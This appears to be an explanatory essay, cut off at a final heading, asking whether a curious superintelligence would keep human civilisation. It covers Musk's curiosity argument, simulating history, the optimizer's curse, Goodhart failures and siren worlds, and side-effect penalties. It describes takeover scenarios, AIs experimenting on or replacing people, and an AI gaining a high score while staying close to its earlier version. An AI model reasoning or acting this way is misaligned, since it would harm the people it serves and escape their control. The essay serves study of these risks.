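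A large company now backs the idea. The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control* reports that Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI that February. NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow* quotes a mission statement from SpaceX's stock-market filing that includes the aim "to understand the true nature of the universe". HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類* reports that Musk spoke more cautiously in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast in October 2026, saying that a curious AI might prefer to see humans keep developing and spread to several planets.

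The argument is that the AI values knowledge, that humans are a rich source of it, and that keeping their civilisation alive is the best way to learn from them. Sparing people would take so few resources that the AI would not need to find them fascinating, as long as it learned more from them than it could by using the same sunlight and rock for something else.

### Whether the AI would want to know

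In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could replace curiosity with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. Suppose the sand counter has two plans for getting tourists off the beach and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The better plan would add 100 points to its score and the other 60, so it can expect 80 if it picks blindly. If it first studies the tourists and learns which plan is better, it gets 100. The information is therefore worth 20 points, and the AI will give up as many as 20 to get it. Once it knows which plan is better, studying the tourists further is worth nothing.

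Such an AI could explore on an enormous scale and still stop exploring eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one whose goal is to make the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over in all the other galaxies without getting bored.

Musk would avoid this problem if xAI could make understanding the universe the AI's final goal, but Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. Developers train an AI by rewarding some actions and discouraging others, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, which it could achieve by emptying the Solar System. An AI that was curious only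 about things that already exist might stop people having children, because children would complicate what it was trying to understand.

An AI might also equate interest with complexity. In information theory, a message carries more information the harder it is to predict. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can often guess what comes next. Random letters carry almost five. By that measure, a page of gibberish is more interesting than a page of any novel, and Alexander suggests that an AI using such a measure might eventually replace people with random noise.

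In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds a similar problem in Musk's wording. If the AI's goal is to understand the universe, it can most easily work out where humanity will go if humanity goes nowhere. Mowshowitz thinks Musk shifts from understanding the universe to watching interesting things happen in it, which would be a different goal.

Grok's behaviour is some evidence that it is hard to get an AI to seek the truth in the way its makers intend. In 2025, after an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* on the If Anyone Builds It website. But a chatbot's reaction to an instruction is only weak evidence about how better training might affect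 a superintelligence.

Patel's objection that an AI could be devoted to scientific truth without caring about people would apply even if the training worked. His examples were physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, who made real discoveries while serving those regimes. Musk answered that a physicist who can't escape a system will work within it, and may not believe in it. This may excuse some of the physicists, but it doesn't show that a love of truth leads to concern for people. Musk also said he would remind Grok who its "daddy" is and tell it to expand human consciousness. If that worked, people would be safe because of the instruction rather than Grok's curiosity.

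### Whether people would stay interesting

A curious AI would probably prefer people to rocks, the comparison Musk likes to make, but it would have other options. Patel suggested that people are less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that the extra robots would all be identical, so a few more would teach the AI very little. Patel pointed out that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, and Mowshowitz makes the same objection. Alexander asks whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, and suspects that a thousand years of studying humans would make the lizard-people more appealing. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human.

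That doesn't quite refute Musk, because the AI could keep humans as well as its million varieties. Humans would only need to be more informative than one more variety, and they have the advantage that nobody designed them. An AI that expects to meet aliens may want to know what evolution tends to produce, and humans are the only evolved species known to have built advanced technology. Even an indifferent AI might study them for that reason. But it could also learn from Earth's other animals or breed new species in a laboratory, and each further century of watching people would probably teach it less about aliens than the one before.

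How fast people lose their interest depends on what the AI wants to know. Suppose it wants to find out what share of people would obey a cruel order, and the true share is about half. A random sample of n people gives an answer with a typical error of

0.5 ÷ √n.

The standard error of an estimated proportion is at most half a percentage point with 10,000 people and about 0.0006 of a percentage point with eight billion. The extra precision hardly justifies preserving a whole planet of people. An AI interested in general facts about humans could learn most of them from a small captive population and then end the study. Alexander compares this with scientists who built colonies of contented rats, observed them, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

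Studying a sample of captive humans could not reveal particular events, such as what songs people in Brazil would have written in 2300. Musk's question about where humanity will go concerns such events, so it could hold an AI's attention for as long as humanity lasts. His argument is therefore strongest for an AI that wants to follow the particular course of human history, and much weaker for one that wants to discover general laws.

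### Whether it would leave them free

An AI that never tired of people might still treat them badly. Musk defends his plan by pointing out that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them, though humans have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories. Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He writes that a curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Fortune (2023) recalled the 1967 short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills all but five people and tortures them for ever.

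Finding out why something happens usually takes a comparison. If people become happier after a new medicine arrives, an onlooker can't tell whether the medicine is the cause. An experimenter can find out by giving it to a random half of them and using the rest as a control group. A free civilisation provides no such control group, because its history happens only once and everything changes at once. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are an inefficient way of producing truths.

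The AI might leave humans alone because interfering would spoil what it wanted to observe. But this motive would keep it from helping people as well as from experimenting on them. It would have no reason to stop a plague, and might let a war continue to see how it ended. It also might not need real humans to observe if it could simulate their history well enough.

### What simulating a history requires

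In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near the man who then shot the archduke. The killing set off the crisis that led to the First World War. Suppose an AI wants to know whether the war would have happened anyway. It would need a description of the world that morning to start from, a model of human behaviour that predicts what each person does next in any situation, and enough computing power to run the model moment by moment. It could then correct the driver's mistake in the simulation and see what followed.

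The amount of work a simulation takes depends on how detailed it is. Alexander thinks an AI might make do with something like the computer game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than bundles of preferences about traffic. At the other extreme, it could try to track every atom. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considers a case in between, where the computer simulates every human brain in full but the surroundings only well enough that nobody notices anything odd. It can leave out most of the Earth's interior and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looks through a microscope.

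Bostrom supposes that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, at 30 million seconds a year, and that a brain does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. All human mental history then takes

100 billion × 50 × 30 million × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) = 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations.

Bostrom's paper estimates that simulating all of human history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. This is about 15 times too low, but the error hardly matters because estimates of the brain's computing power vary a thousandfold. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could do 10⁴² operations a second, compared with around 10¹⁸ for today's fastest supercomputers. Dividing the number of operations by the speed gives the time per run. Simulating only 1914 to 2026 would take fewer operations, because that period contains about 470 billion years of human life, roughly a tenth of the total.

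| History | Operations | Time on a planet-mass computer | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, Bostrom's published figures | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | A billionth to a millionth of a second | 30 million to 30 billion years |
| All of it, his inputs multiplied correctly | 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ | 15 billionths to 15 millionths of a second | 500 million to 500 billion years |
| 1914 to 2026 | 1.5 × 10³³ to 1.5 × 10³⁶ | 1.5 billionths to 1.5 millionths of a second | 50 million to 50 billion years |

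The times for the planet-mass computer are averages over many simultaneous runs. A single run would take far longer, because each moment depends on the one before and signals take time to travel. Light needs about 40 thousandths of a second to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. Suppose instead that each run has a machine a few hundred metres across, which needs a millionth of a second per step, and that each step advances history by a thousandth of a second. Simulating the 112 years since 1914 would then take about 3.5 trillion steps, or 41 days. In that time, the whole computer could complete about two trillion such runs, even on the highest estimate of how much computation a brain does.

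Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but these estimates suggest that computing power might not be the main obstacle for a superintelligence that could devote a whole planet to computing.

### What a simulation could not show

Bostrom's figures cover the computing needed but not the data. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its nerve cells, and their arrangement is a large part of what makes one person act differently from another. An AI might be able to scan the brains of living people, but it can't do this for the dead. If someone who died in 1930 left 100 pages of letters, those pages contain perhaps 200,000 characters. At Shannon's rate of one bit per character, that is 200,000 bits, or one bit for every 500 million connections. Countless different people could have written the same pages. The AI would have to invent people who fitted the records, then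 simulate 1914 many times with different invented people to see how much its answer changed.

Even a nearly perfect starting state would not give an accurate history for long. In a chaotic system, small errors keep multiplying. If an error doubles every T days, one that starts at size e reaches size E after

T × log₂(E ÷ e) days.

Small errors in weather forecasts double roughly every two days. A millionfold improvement in the initial measurements allows only about 20 more doublings, so extends the forecast by about 40 days. Weather affects harvests, battles and who is born. If a couple conceive a child an hour later, a different sperm will almost certainly reach the egg, so a shower that sends them home early can change the population of the next century. So a simulation that differs from the real 1914 would soon be full of people who never existed.

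By running the simulation many times, the AI could still learn the odds of different outcomes. It might find that a general war broke out before 1920 in 70 out of 100 runs in which Franz Ferdinand's driver took the wrong turn, and in 55 out of 100 in which he didn't. Climate models similarly describe typical summers without forecasting the weather on a particular afternoon. More computing power would make the estimates more exact but would not reveal what would have happened if the driver had gone the right way.

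Simulating history also takes more computing once that history includes powerful computers. A simulation that continues past the invention of superintelligence has to include the superintelligence, which may do as much computing as the machine running the simulation. The AI could simulate a cruder version, but it would then learn less about how civilisations fare alongside a superintelligence, which might be the question the simulation was meant to answer.

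### Real people as a check on the simulations

The odds estimated from simulations can be no more accurate than the model of human behaviour behind them. If simulated people forgive insults slightly too easily, every run will have too few wars, and even a trillion runs will not correct the error. The AI can find the mistake only by comparing its simulated people with real ones. Musk made a similar point to Patel about training AI systems to design technology, where he thinks that "reality is the best verifier".

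At first, then, simulations could make a living civilisation more valuable, because the AI could test its predictions against it. The value of the tests would fall as the model improved. When an event happens to which the AI gave a probability of p, the AI gains −log₂(p) bits of information, which is one bit at even odds but only about 0.0145 bits at 99%. Chaos would keep some human events unpredictable for ever, but surprises improve a model only if the model was wrong. After ten thousand tosses of a fair coin, for example, an observer would learn almost nothing about the coin from one more toss, even though its result is still unpredictable.

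A few thousand captives would be enough for some tests, such as checking a model of how memory works. They would be much less useful for testing predictions about how nations of several hundred million people behave, especially because captivity would change how the captives behaved. An AI could fully test its predictions about a large, free civilisation only by observing one. This is the best reason that curiosity gives an AI for letting people govern themselves.

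The need to test its simulations might not give an AI enough reason to preserve humans. It could build a model from events before 1900 and test it against records of the twentieth century. People who know that a superintelligence is watching them may also behave differently than they would if none existed, so old archives could be better evidence of how people behave without one. An AI that wanted general knowledge about human societies would probably have less and less reason to keep a whole civilisation as its simulations improved. One that cared about this particular civilisation's future could not replace it with a simulation, because the simulation would show a different future.

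Musk later said, in an interview released on 1 December 2026, that humans could also be a safeguard if digital superintelligence proved unreliable, because they have already shown their resilience on Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*. A simulation could not replace them as a safeguard, since it would fail along with the computers. But the AI would preserve people for this reason only if it thought its own failure possible and cared what happened afterwards, and it would need only enough of them to start again.

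### Whether a copy preserves a civilisation

In the same interview, Musk described a record meant to survive a dark age. He put a copy of Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, engraved on glass, in the Tesla that is orbiting the Sun, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). He was thinking of the Romans, who built aqueducts by methods that Europe later forgot. Such a record can help a civilisation recover if people survive to read it.

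Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values humans as historical relics. It might preserve our brains as if in amber, or keep a file of how our atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting, or aliens who bought the file might revive people in a kind of zoo, where they could debate whether everyone had really died.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person could survive as an emulation. On one view, a person survives if someone later has memories, plans and a character that continue theirs in the right way, whatever that someone is made of. A running emulation might qualify. On another view, a person is a living animal and dies when the animal does. The first view has a problem if a computer runs two copies at once. The copies are two people, so they can't both be the original, and nothing singles out one of them. Derek Parfit concluded that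 identity matters less than people suppose, and that having one's mental life continue is what counts, even if it continues in two copies. Others conclude that neither copy is the original. This seems natural if the scan does no harm, because someone who walked out of the scanner and learned that the AI now meant to kill them would take little comfort from having been copied.

Everyone alive in a civilisation dies within about 120 years, but the civilisation continues because each generation hands its languages, laws and quarrels on to the next. Emulations might therefore carry on human civilisation even if they were not the people whose brains the AI had scanned, much as children carry on their parents' society. They would have to be running, in contact with one another and able to change things. A stored file would not carry on civilisation until somebody restarted it. Nor would a simulation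 of 1914, because its people would re-enact an earlier stage of our history instead of taking over where we left off.

Self-government would be harder to preserve in a simulation than civilisation. Whoever runs the computer can pause the simulated people, rewind them or edit their opinions, and those people might never find out. Unless the operator somehow gave up these powers, they would live under a keeper, as people on a protected Earth would, but this keeper could also rewrite their memories.

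### If simulated people are conscious

Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he expects that a merely curious AI wouldn't care, but the answer matters to everyone else. If they aren't conscious, an AI could simulate wars without hurting anyone, but moving humanity into a computer would leave nobody there to experience anything. If they are, a copied civilisation might live on, but every simulated war would have victims. An AI therefore can't consistently treat its simulations as both humanity's survival and harmless calculations.

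The First World War killed at least 15 million people. If simulated people are conscious, a million runs that each include such a war would kill 15 trillion. An AI that gave them only a 1% chance of being conscious would still have to count 150 billion expected deaths, which by Bostrom's figures is more than the number of people who have ever lived. Ending a run could be just as bad, because switching off a simulated 2026 would end eight billion lives at once. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls wrongs done to minds inside a computer "mind crime". Someone who holds the total view could reply that the vast numbers of happy lives in the same runs might outweigh the deaths, depending on which histories the AI chose to run.

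An AI that worried about mind crime could simulate crowds instead of individuals, though its answers would be worse wherever one person's decision mattered. It could also learn by observing the existing civilisation, which would create no new victims. This would give it a reason to keep real people alive, but an AI with such scruples about simulated people would probably not have wanted to kill real ones anyway.

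## Choosing among possible worlds

Even if an AI knows how other histories would have gone, it still has to choose which future to pursue. The simplest method is to generate candidate futures, predict how each would go, score each prediction by the AI's objective, and carry out the plan that leads to the highest score. An AI using this method preserves human civilisation only if a future that keeps it is among the candidates and no other candidate scores higher.

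If the AI considers a million futures, and nothing in its objective favours ours, the chance that it ranks ours first is one in a million. For an AI that counts sand, almost everything that makes our civilisation what it is, such as its languages, laws and music, has no effect on how well it can count. How people use land, metal and energy does affect the count, but some other use would nearly always serve it better.

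The outcome also depends on when the agent stops searching. A satisficer accepts the first option that is good enough, so if it considers the existing world first and finds it acceptable, it changes nothing. A maximiser goes on to consider the other 999,999 candidates. A satisficer is safe for people only while its standard is low enough for the existing world to meet. For example, one that had to be 99.999% sure of the number of grains of sand on Boracay would reject a beach with tourists on it, because they could change the number.

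### Worlds an AI can know and worlds it can reach

Suppose an AI's simulations suggest that the world would be much better in 2026 if the First World War had never happened. The AI can use this as evidence about which institutions work, but it cannot choose that world, because the war has already happened. It could build something similar from now on, but that would be a different option, because the war's dead would stay dead and the AI would have to move, change or remove the eight billion people who already live here. The AI can therefore only choose among futures that are still possible.

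Futures also differ in how likely an AI is to reach them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, define the attainability of an outcome as the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment could bring it about. Let p be that probability for some new world, B the new world's value, F the value of what is left if the attempt fails, C the cost of the transition and K the value of keeping what exists. Replacement is worthwhile by the AI's own standard if

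p × B + (1 − p) × F − C > K.

Suppose K, the value of leaving things alone, is 10. A spectacular world worth 100, with a 5% chance of success and nothing left after a failure, has an expected value of only 5, so the AI should leave things alone. A modest improvement worth 12, with a 95% chance of success, 5 left after a failure and a loss of 1 from the transition, has an expected value of 10.65, which is more than K. The modest plan might well reform human civilisation rather than replace it, since futures similar to the present tend to be easier to reach. But greater capability raises p, the chance of success, and a superintelligence would find very different futures much easier to reach than people would.

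An AI that plans far ahead might replace our civilisation even if the transition destroyed a great deal of value. Suppose a new civilisation would produce 1% more value each year than ours, and the changeover would destroy as much value as ours produces in a century. The AI would break even after 10,000 years, a short time for an AI that plans for billions. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, all the later gains would be worth just one year of our civilisation's output, and it would keep us. The AI's objective would also determine which losses it counted. An indifferent AI would count the energy and time that a changeover took but not the deaths.

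### Why the winner disappoints

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI knows what each future is worth. Real predictions contain errors, and the option with the highest estimate tends to be one that was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is 0.85 more than the chosen option is worth.

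The more worlds an AI scores, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks. Suppose each of a million worlds has a true value drawn from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's scoring errors independently follow the same curve. Each score is the sum of a value and an error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from the standard curve averages about 4.9, a little under the ceiling of √(2 ln N) that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives for N draws. The winning world therefore scores about 1.41 × 4.9 = 6.9 on average. Because values and errors are equally spread out, half of any score is error on average, so the winner is worth only about 3.4. The best world on the list is worth about 4.9, but the AI will probably miss it.

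A world worth 3.4 is still better than almost every other candidate, so the curse alone does not give the AI a reason to keep the existing world. An AI that understood the curse could halve all its scores, but the candidates would stay in the same order. The correction matters only when the AI compares the winner with something whose value it knows more exactly, which might be true of the existing world. If the AI knew the existing world's value exactly but took the winner's score at face value, it would keep the existing world only if that world were worth more than 6.9, as about three worlds in a trillion are. If it corrected the score, the threshold would fall to 3.4.

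| Worlds searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | How good the present must be for a careful AI to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 4.6 | 2.3 | Best 1 in 90 |
| A million | 6.9 | 3.4 | Best 1 in 3,400 |
| A trillion | 10.1 | 5.0 | Best 1 in 4 million |

A careful AI can also make things worse. If the present were worth 3, only about 1,350 of the million worlds would beat it. The AI would still replace it, with roughly a 27% chance that the new world was worse. The curse is milder when one option really is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting some faulty simulation figures in their paper, confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

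AI systems that revise themselves already show the effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a small set of test questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. The final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

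Hu and Tang also give a rule for replacing an incumbent. If μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is how much those effects vary, and e is the typical size of the measurement error, the measured gain should exceed

−μ × e² ÷ s².

Suppose the average proposal does harm worth 5 points, the effects vary by 5 and the error is 10. The rule then requires a measured gain of 20 points. Most random changes to a working society would probably do harm, and predictions about new civilisations would be uncertain, so a similar rule would require a large predicted gain to justify replacing ours. However, the rule assumes independent errors and accounts for only one step ahead. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the more cautious rules did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher. A superintelligence could also reduce the error by studying the candidates for longer, which would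 lower the required gain.

### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are mild because very large ones are so rare. Extreme values are much more common in heavy-tailed distributions, such as those of fortunes or earthquake sizes. Suppose the million worlds are the same as before, but the error now exceeds x with probability 1 ÷ x³, for any x above 1. The errors vary less than before, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, so the scores track true values slightly better across all million worlds. But among the highest-scoring worlds, the scores hardly track true values at all. The top world typically scores around 110, nearly all of which is error, and its expected true value is about 0.04, which is hardly better than that of a world picked at random.

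Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, describes this kind of failure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the severity of the failure depends on the tails of the error, meaning how likely very large errors are. In one simulation, they scored 100,000 versions of a content recommendation algorithm using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the version with the highest score had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

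Heavy-tailed errors could make the AI more likely to keep the present world if it knows about them, but less likely if it doesn't. An AI that knew would distrust very high scores and choose a world with a moderately good score, about 4 in this example, and an expected true value of about 1.4. It would keep the present world if that were among the best 75,000 or so of the million, instead of the best 300. An AI that assumed its errors were normally distributed would halve the winning score of 110, estimate the world's true value at 55, and replace almost any civilisation with a world no better than average.

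Nobody knows how the errors in a comparison of civilisations would be distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined two models that score language models' answers and found that the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. There are also reasons to expect worse errors in a plan to remake the world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that a system that changes its own environment creates feedback loops, which can produce heavy tails. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model fits past data almost perfectly but recommends the most extreme treatment available, which achieves nothing. The data contained little information about that extreme, and a new civilisation would be further from any past data than a new medicine is.

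*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that not every imperfect measure fails under optimisation pressure. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call a case benign if the goal keeps rising even as the measure becomes less informative among the top candidates. The example with normally distributed errors is benign because its winners get better as the search grows.

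### Worlds that look better than they are

That example also assumed that the errors were unrelated to the values. Armstrong's thought experiment about siren worlds shows how they might be connected. In it, a malicious superintelligence can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who decide whether to bring one about. It designs a world that passes every check the inspectors know how to make, but hides terrible suffering in the parts too complicated for them to examine. If such worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will find them even without a malicious designer, and they will score very well.

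A "marketing world" is the world that best impresses the inspectors, whatever else is true of it. It need not contain hidden horrors. People in a good world have other things to do than announce all day that they are happy in case someone is watching, but an AI running a world of puppets could make every puppet do so. Because the search picks the highest-scoring world, it may choose a marketing world even if good worlds are far more numerous.

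The mathematics of Majka and El-Mhamdi covers a simple version. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and a correlation of −0.75 with true value, so that bad worlds tend to get scores that are too high. The scores are exactly as spread out as before, and the winner again scores about 6.9. But a world's expected true value is now minus a quarter of its score, which is about −1.7 for the winner. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell this search from the earlier one, in which the winner's expected true value was 3.4.

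An indifferent AI would not make this mistake, since a world full of paperclips really is what a paperclip maximiser is looking for. The danger is greatest with an AI that tries to find the morally best world but identifies it by a simpler test, such as whether people would approve if they saw it. Adding tests gives only limited protection, because the search then favours worlds that pass those tests too, whether or not they are good.

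Limiting the search is safer, but a search wide enough to include a world much better than the present can also include one that only seems better. Armstrong imagines people making 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future, which gives 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33 million worlds. Although that is a large search, nobody designed these worlds to impress anyone, so a siren world is unlikely to be among them unless one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that designs worlds to impress. He also considers choosing the best of a thousand random worlds, which would almost certainly avoid siren worlds but would probably not find a good world either.

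### When the objective leaves something out

An AI could predict every future perfectly and still choose badly if its objective omitted something important. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays the best possible experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not the real things, so it has only the feelings. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail.

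How much it matters to leave one value out of an AI's objective depends on how values combine. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between pleasure and novelty. If the result's true value is pleasure multiplied by novelty, the best split is 50 and 50, worth 2,500. An AI whose objective includes only pleasure puts all 100 units into it, and the resulting world is worth nothing. If the true value is pleasure plus novelty, the same AI creates a world worth 100, as good as any other split. Yudkowsky's examples are frightening because he treats values as more like the first case. He supports this with intuitions that many people share, but he does not show that every important value works this way.

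*On the fragility of values*, a reply, argues that values are fragile while people are trying to define them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. The multiplication example supports this. Suppose an AI values pleasure times novelty, and also values paperclips at one point per unit. It will put all its resources into pleasure and novelty, because the next unit of either adds as many as 50 points, while a unit of paperclips adds one. The extra goal does no harm here as long as the AI loses little by ignoring it. A comment on the reply adds that a world can contain a lot of something that nobody is trying to maximise, as ours contains a lot of carbon dioxide. Good things may also be plentiful without anyone maximising them, but nobody can count on that after a search that had no reason to keep them.

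If value is fragile, that is a reason to preserve human values, but a future that preserves them could still replace human civilisation. Yudkowsky, for example, says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, provided that something in their making carried human values forward.

Marklund and colleagues compare the risk of a faulty objective with the value of the present. Their "contemporary value" is roughly what the designer has before using any AI, and an agent that knows nothing leaves it more or less intact, much as a robot with random controls merely falls over. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would be far more dangerous, because it would succeed. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent does at least tolerably well only if its objective contains at least

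D ÷ p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over what the environment might be like, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. One safe outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it and will need alternatives.

This bound can be low. If a tolerable outcome scores 0.5, a random objective yields about 0.01 on average, and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than most photographs. It becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer than that. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption, and they expect the difficulty to remain. Their other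 main result is that even a poor objective can improve on the present if the designers limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount.

### Penalties for changing the world

Designers who cannot list everything that matters could have an AI treat the existing world as a rough guide to what does. The usual method is to penalise side effects. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the general form as the agent's ordinary reward minus β times the distance between the state the agent brings about and a "baseline" state chosen for comparison. β sets the weight of the penalty.

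Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It measures the deviation by which states the agent can no longer reach. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and a vase is whole in 50 of them. An agent that moves the vase can put it back, so the deviation is 0. An agent that breaks the vase can never again reach those 50 states, so the deviation is 0.5. Extinction would bring a large penalty under this rule, and a record of humanity would reduce the penalty only if the agent could use it to restore what was lost.

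Attainable utility preservation measures abilities instead of states. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals that have little to do with its task. An attainable utility, written Q, is how well the agent could do at one of these goals if it took a certain action and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

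R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s).

R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. PENALTY adds up, over all the auxiliary goals, how much Q after action a differs from Q after doing nothing. SCALE normalises the penalty, and one natural choice for it is the sum of the Qs after doing nothing.

Suppose an AI has to build a data centre, and its auxiliary goals are to grow wheat and to build houses. If it does nothing, its attainable utility for each auxiliary goal is 5. A data centre covering Earth's farmland has a reward of 10 but lowers wheat to 1 and houses to 2, so the penalty is (4 + 3) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A data centre in orbit has a reward of 8 and lowers only wheat, to 4.5, so the penalty is 0.05. With λ at 1, the AI builds on Earth, because the reward minus λ times the penalty is 9.3 there and 7.95 in orbit. With λ at 5, it builds in orbit, because the totals are 6.5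 on Earth and 7.75 in orbit. If λ is above 160, it builds nothing.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the AI first took over the world's factories, so that both attainable utilities rose from 5 to 50, the penalty would be 9, or 45 points with λ at 5. This discourages an AI from seizing power, and preventing that probably matters more to people than protecting any vase.

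*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes early tests in small simulated worlds, where agents did their tasks and avoided side effects even when the designers generated the auxiliary goals at random, without reference to what people wanted to protect. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended the tests to SafeLife, a set of puzzles full of patterns that grow and collapse when an agent disturbs them. A single random goal prevented many side effects there, with little loss of task performance.

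*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three serious gaps remaining in the method. The agent must work out the best possible performance at every auxiliary goal, the designers have no principled way of choosing λ, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will break a safety limit. The second gap matters a great deal because a poor choice of λ puts the data centre on the farmland.

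The penalty also depends on what the AI can do, which people's survival may not affect much. An AI that could recreate people later might empty the Earth of people and lose hardly any of its abilities, which is also a problem for Turchin's argument from option value. Relative reachability has the same weakness. The penalty and relative reachability both protect best against an AI that can't undo what it does, so they may fail with a superintelligence.

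Companies that train language models commonly use a different penalty, which protects a way of behaving rather than a state of the world. It penalises a model for behaving unlike an earlier version of itself. The measure of this difference, KL divergence, rises only slightly if the AI behaves normally almost all the time. If the earlier model would take a certain action once in a billion decisions and the new one takes it once in a thousand, the divergence rises by only about 0.013. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scoring errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous score in this way while staying close to its earlier version and becoming no more useful. Replacing a civilisation might also require very few unusual actions.

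### What the existing world reveals about its people

Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that an AI could learn what to preserve from the state the world is already in. In their standard example, a robot enters a room with a vase in the middle. Someone has lived there for some time, so if the vase is still whole, that person has probably been walking round it. The robot estimates, for each set of preferences the person might have, how likely that person would have been to leave the room as it is. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase had a 50% chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room. The chance of it surviving ten crossings would be 1 in 1,024. A whole vase is therefore about a thousand times more likely if the person was careful. Shah's team showed that a robot in small simulated rooms could use this reasoning to avoid the vase without being told to.

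A civilisation contains a vast amount of evidence of this kind. People have repaired some cathedrals for 800 years, so an AI could conclude that people want those cathedrals to stand. But the method depends on the assumption that people mostly got what they were trying to get. An AI that relied too heavily on this assumption would conclude that people also wanted poverty, traffic and war. The state of the world also provides no evidence of preferences that nobody has had the power to act on, such as a wish not to age.

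### Which world the AI treats as the starting point

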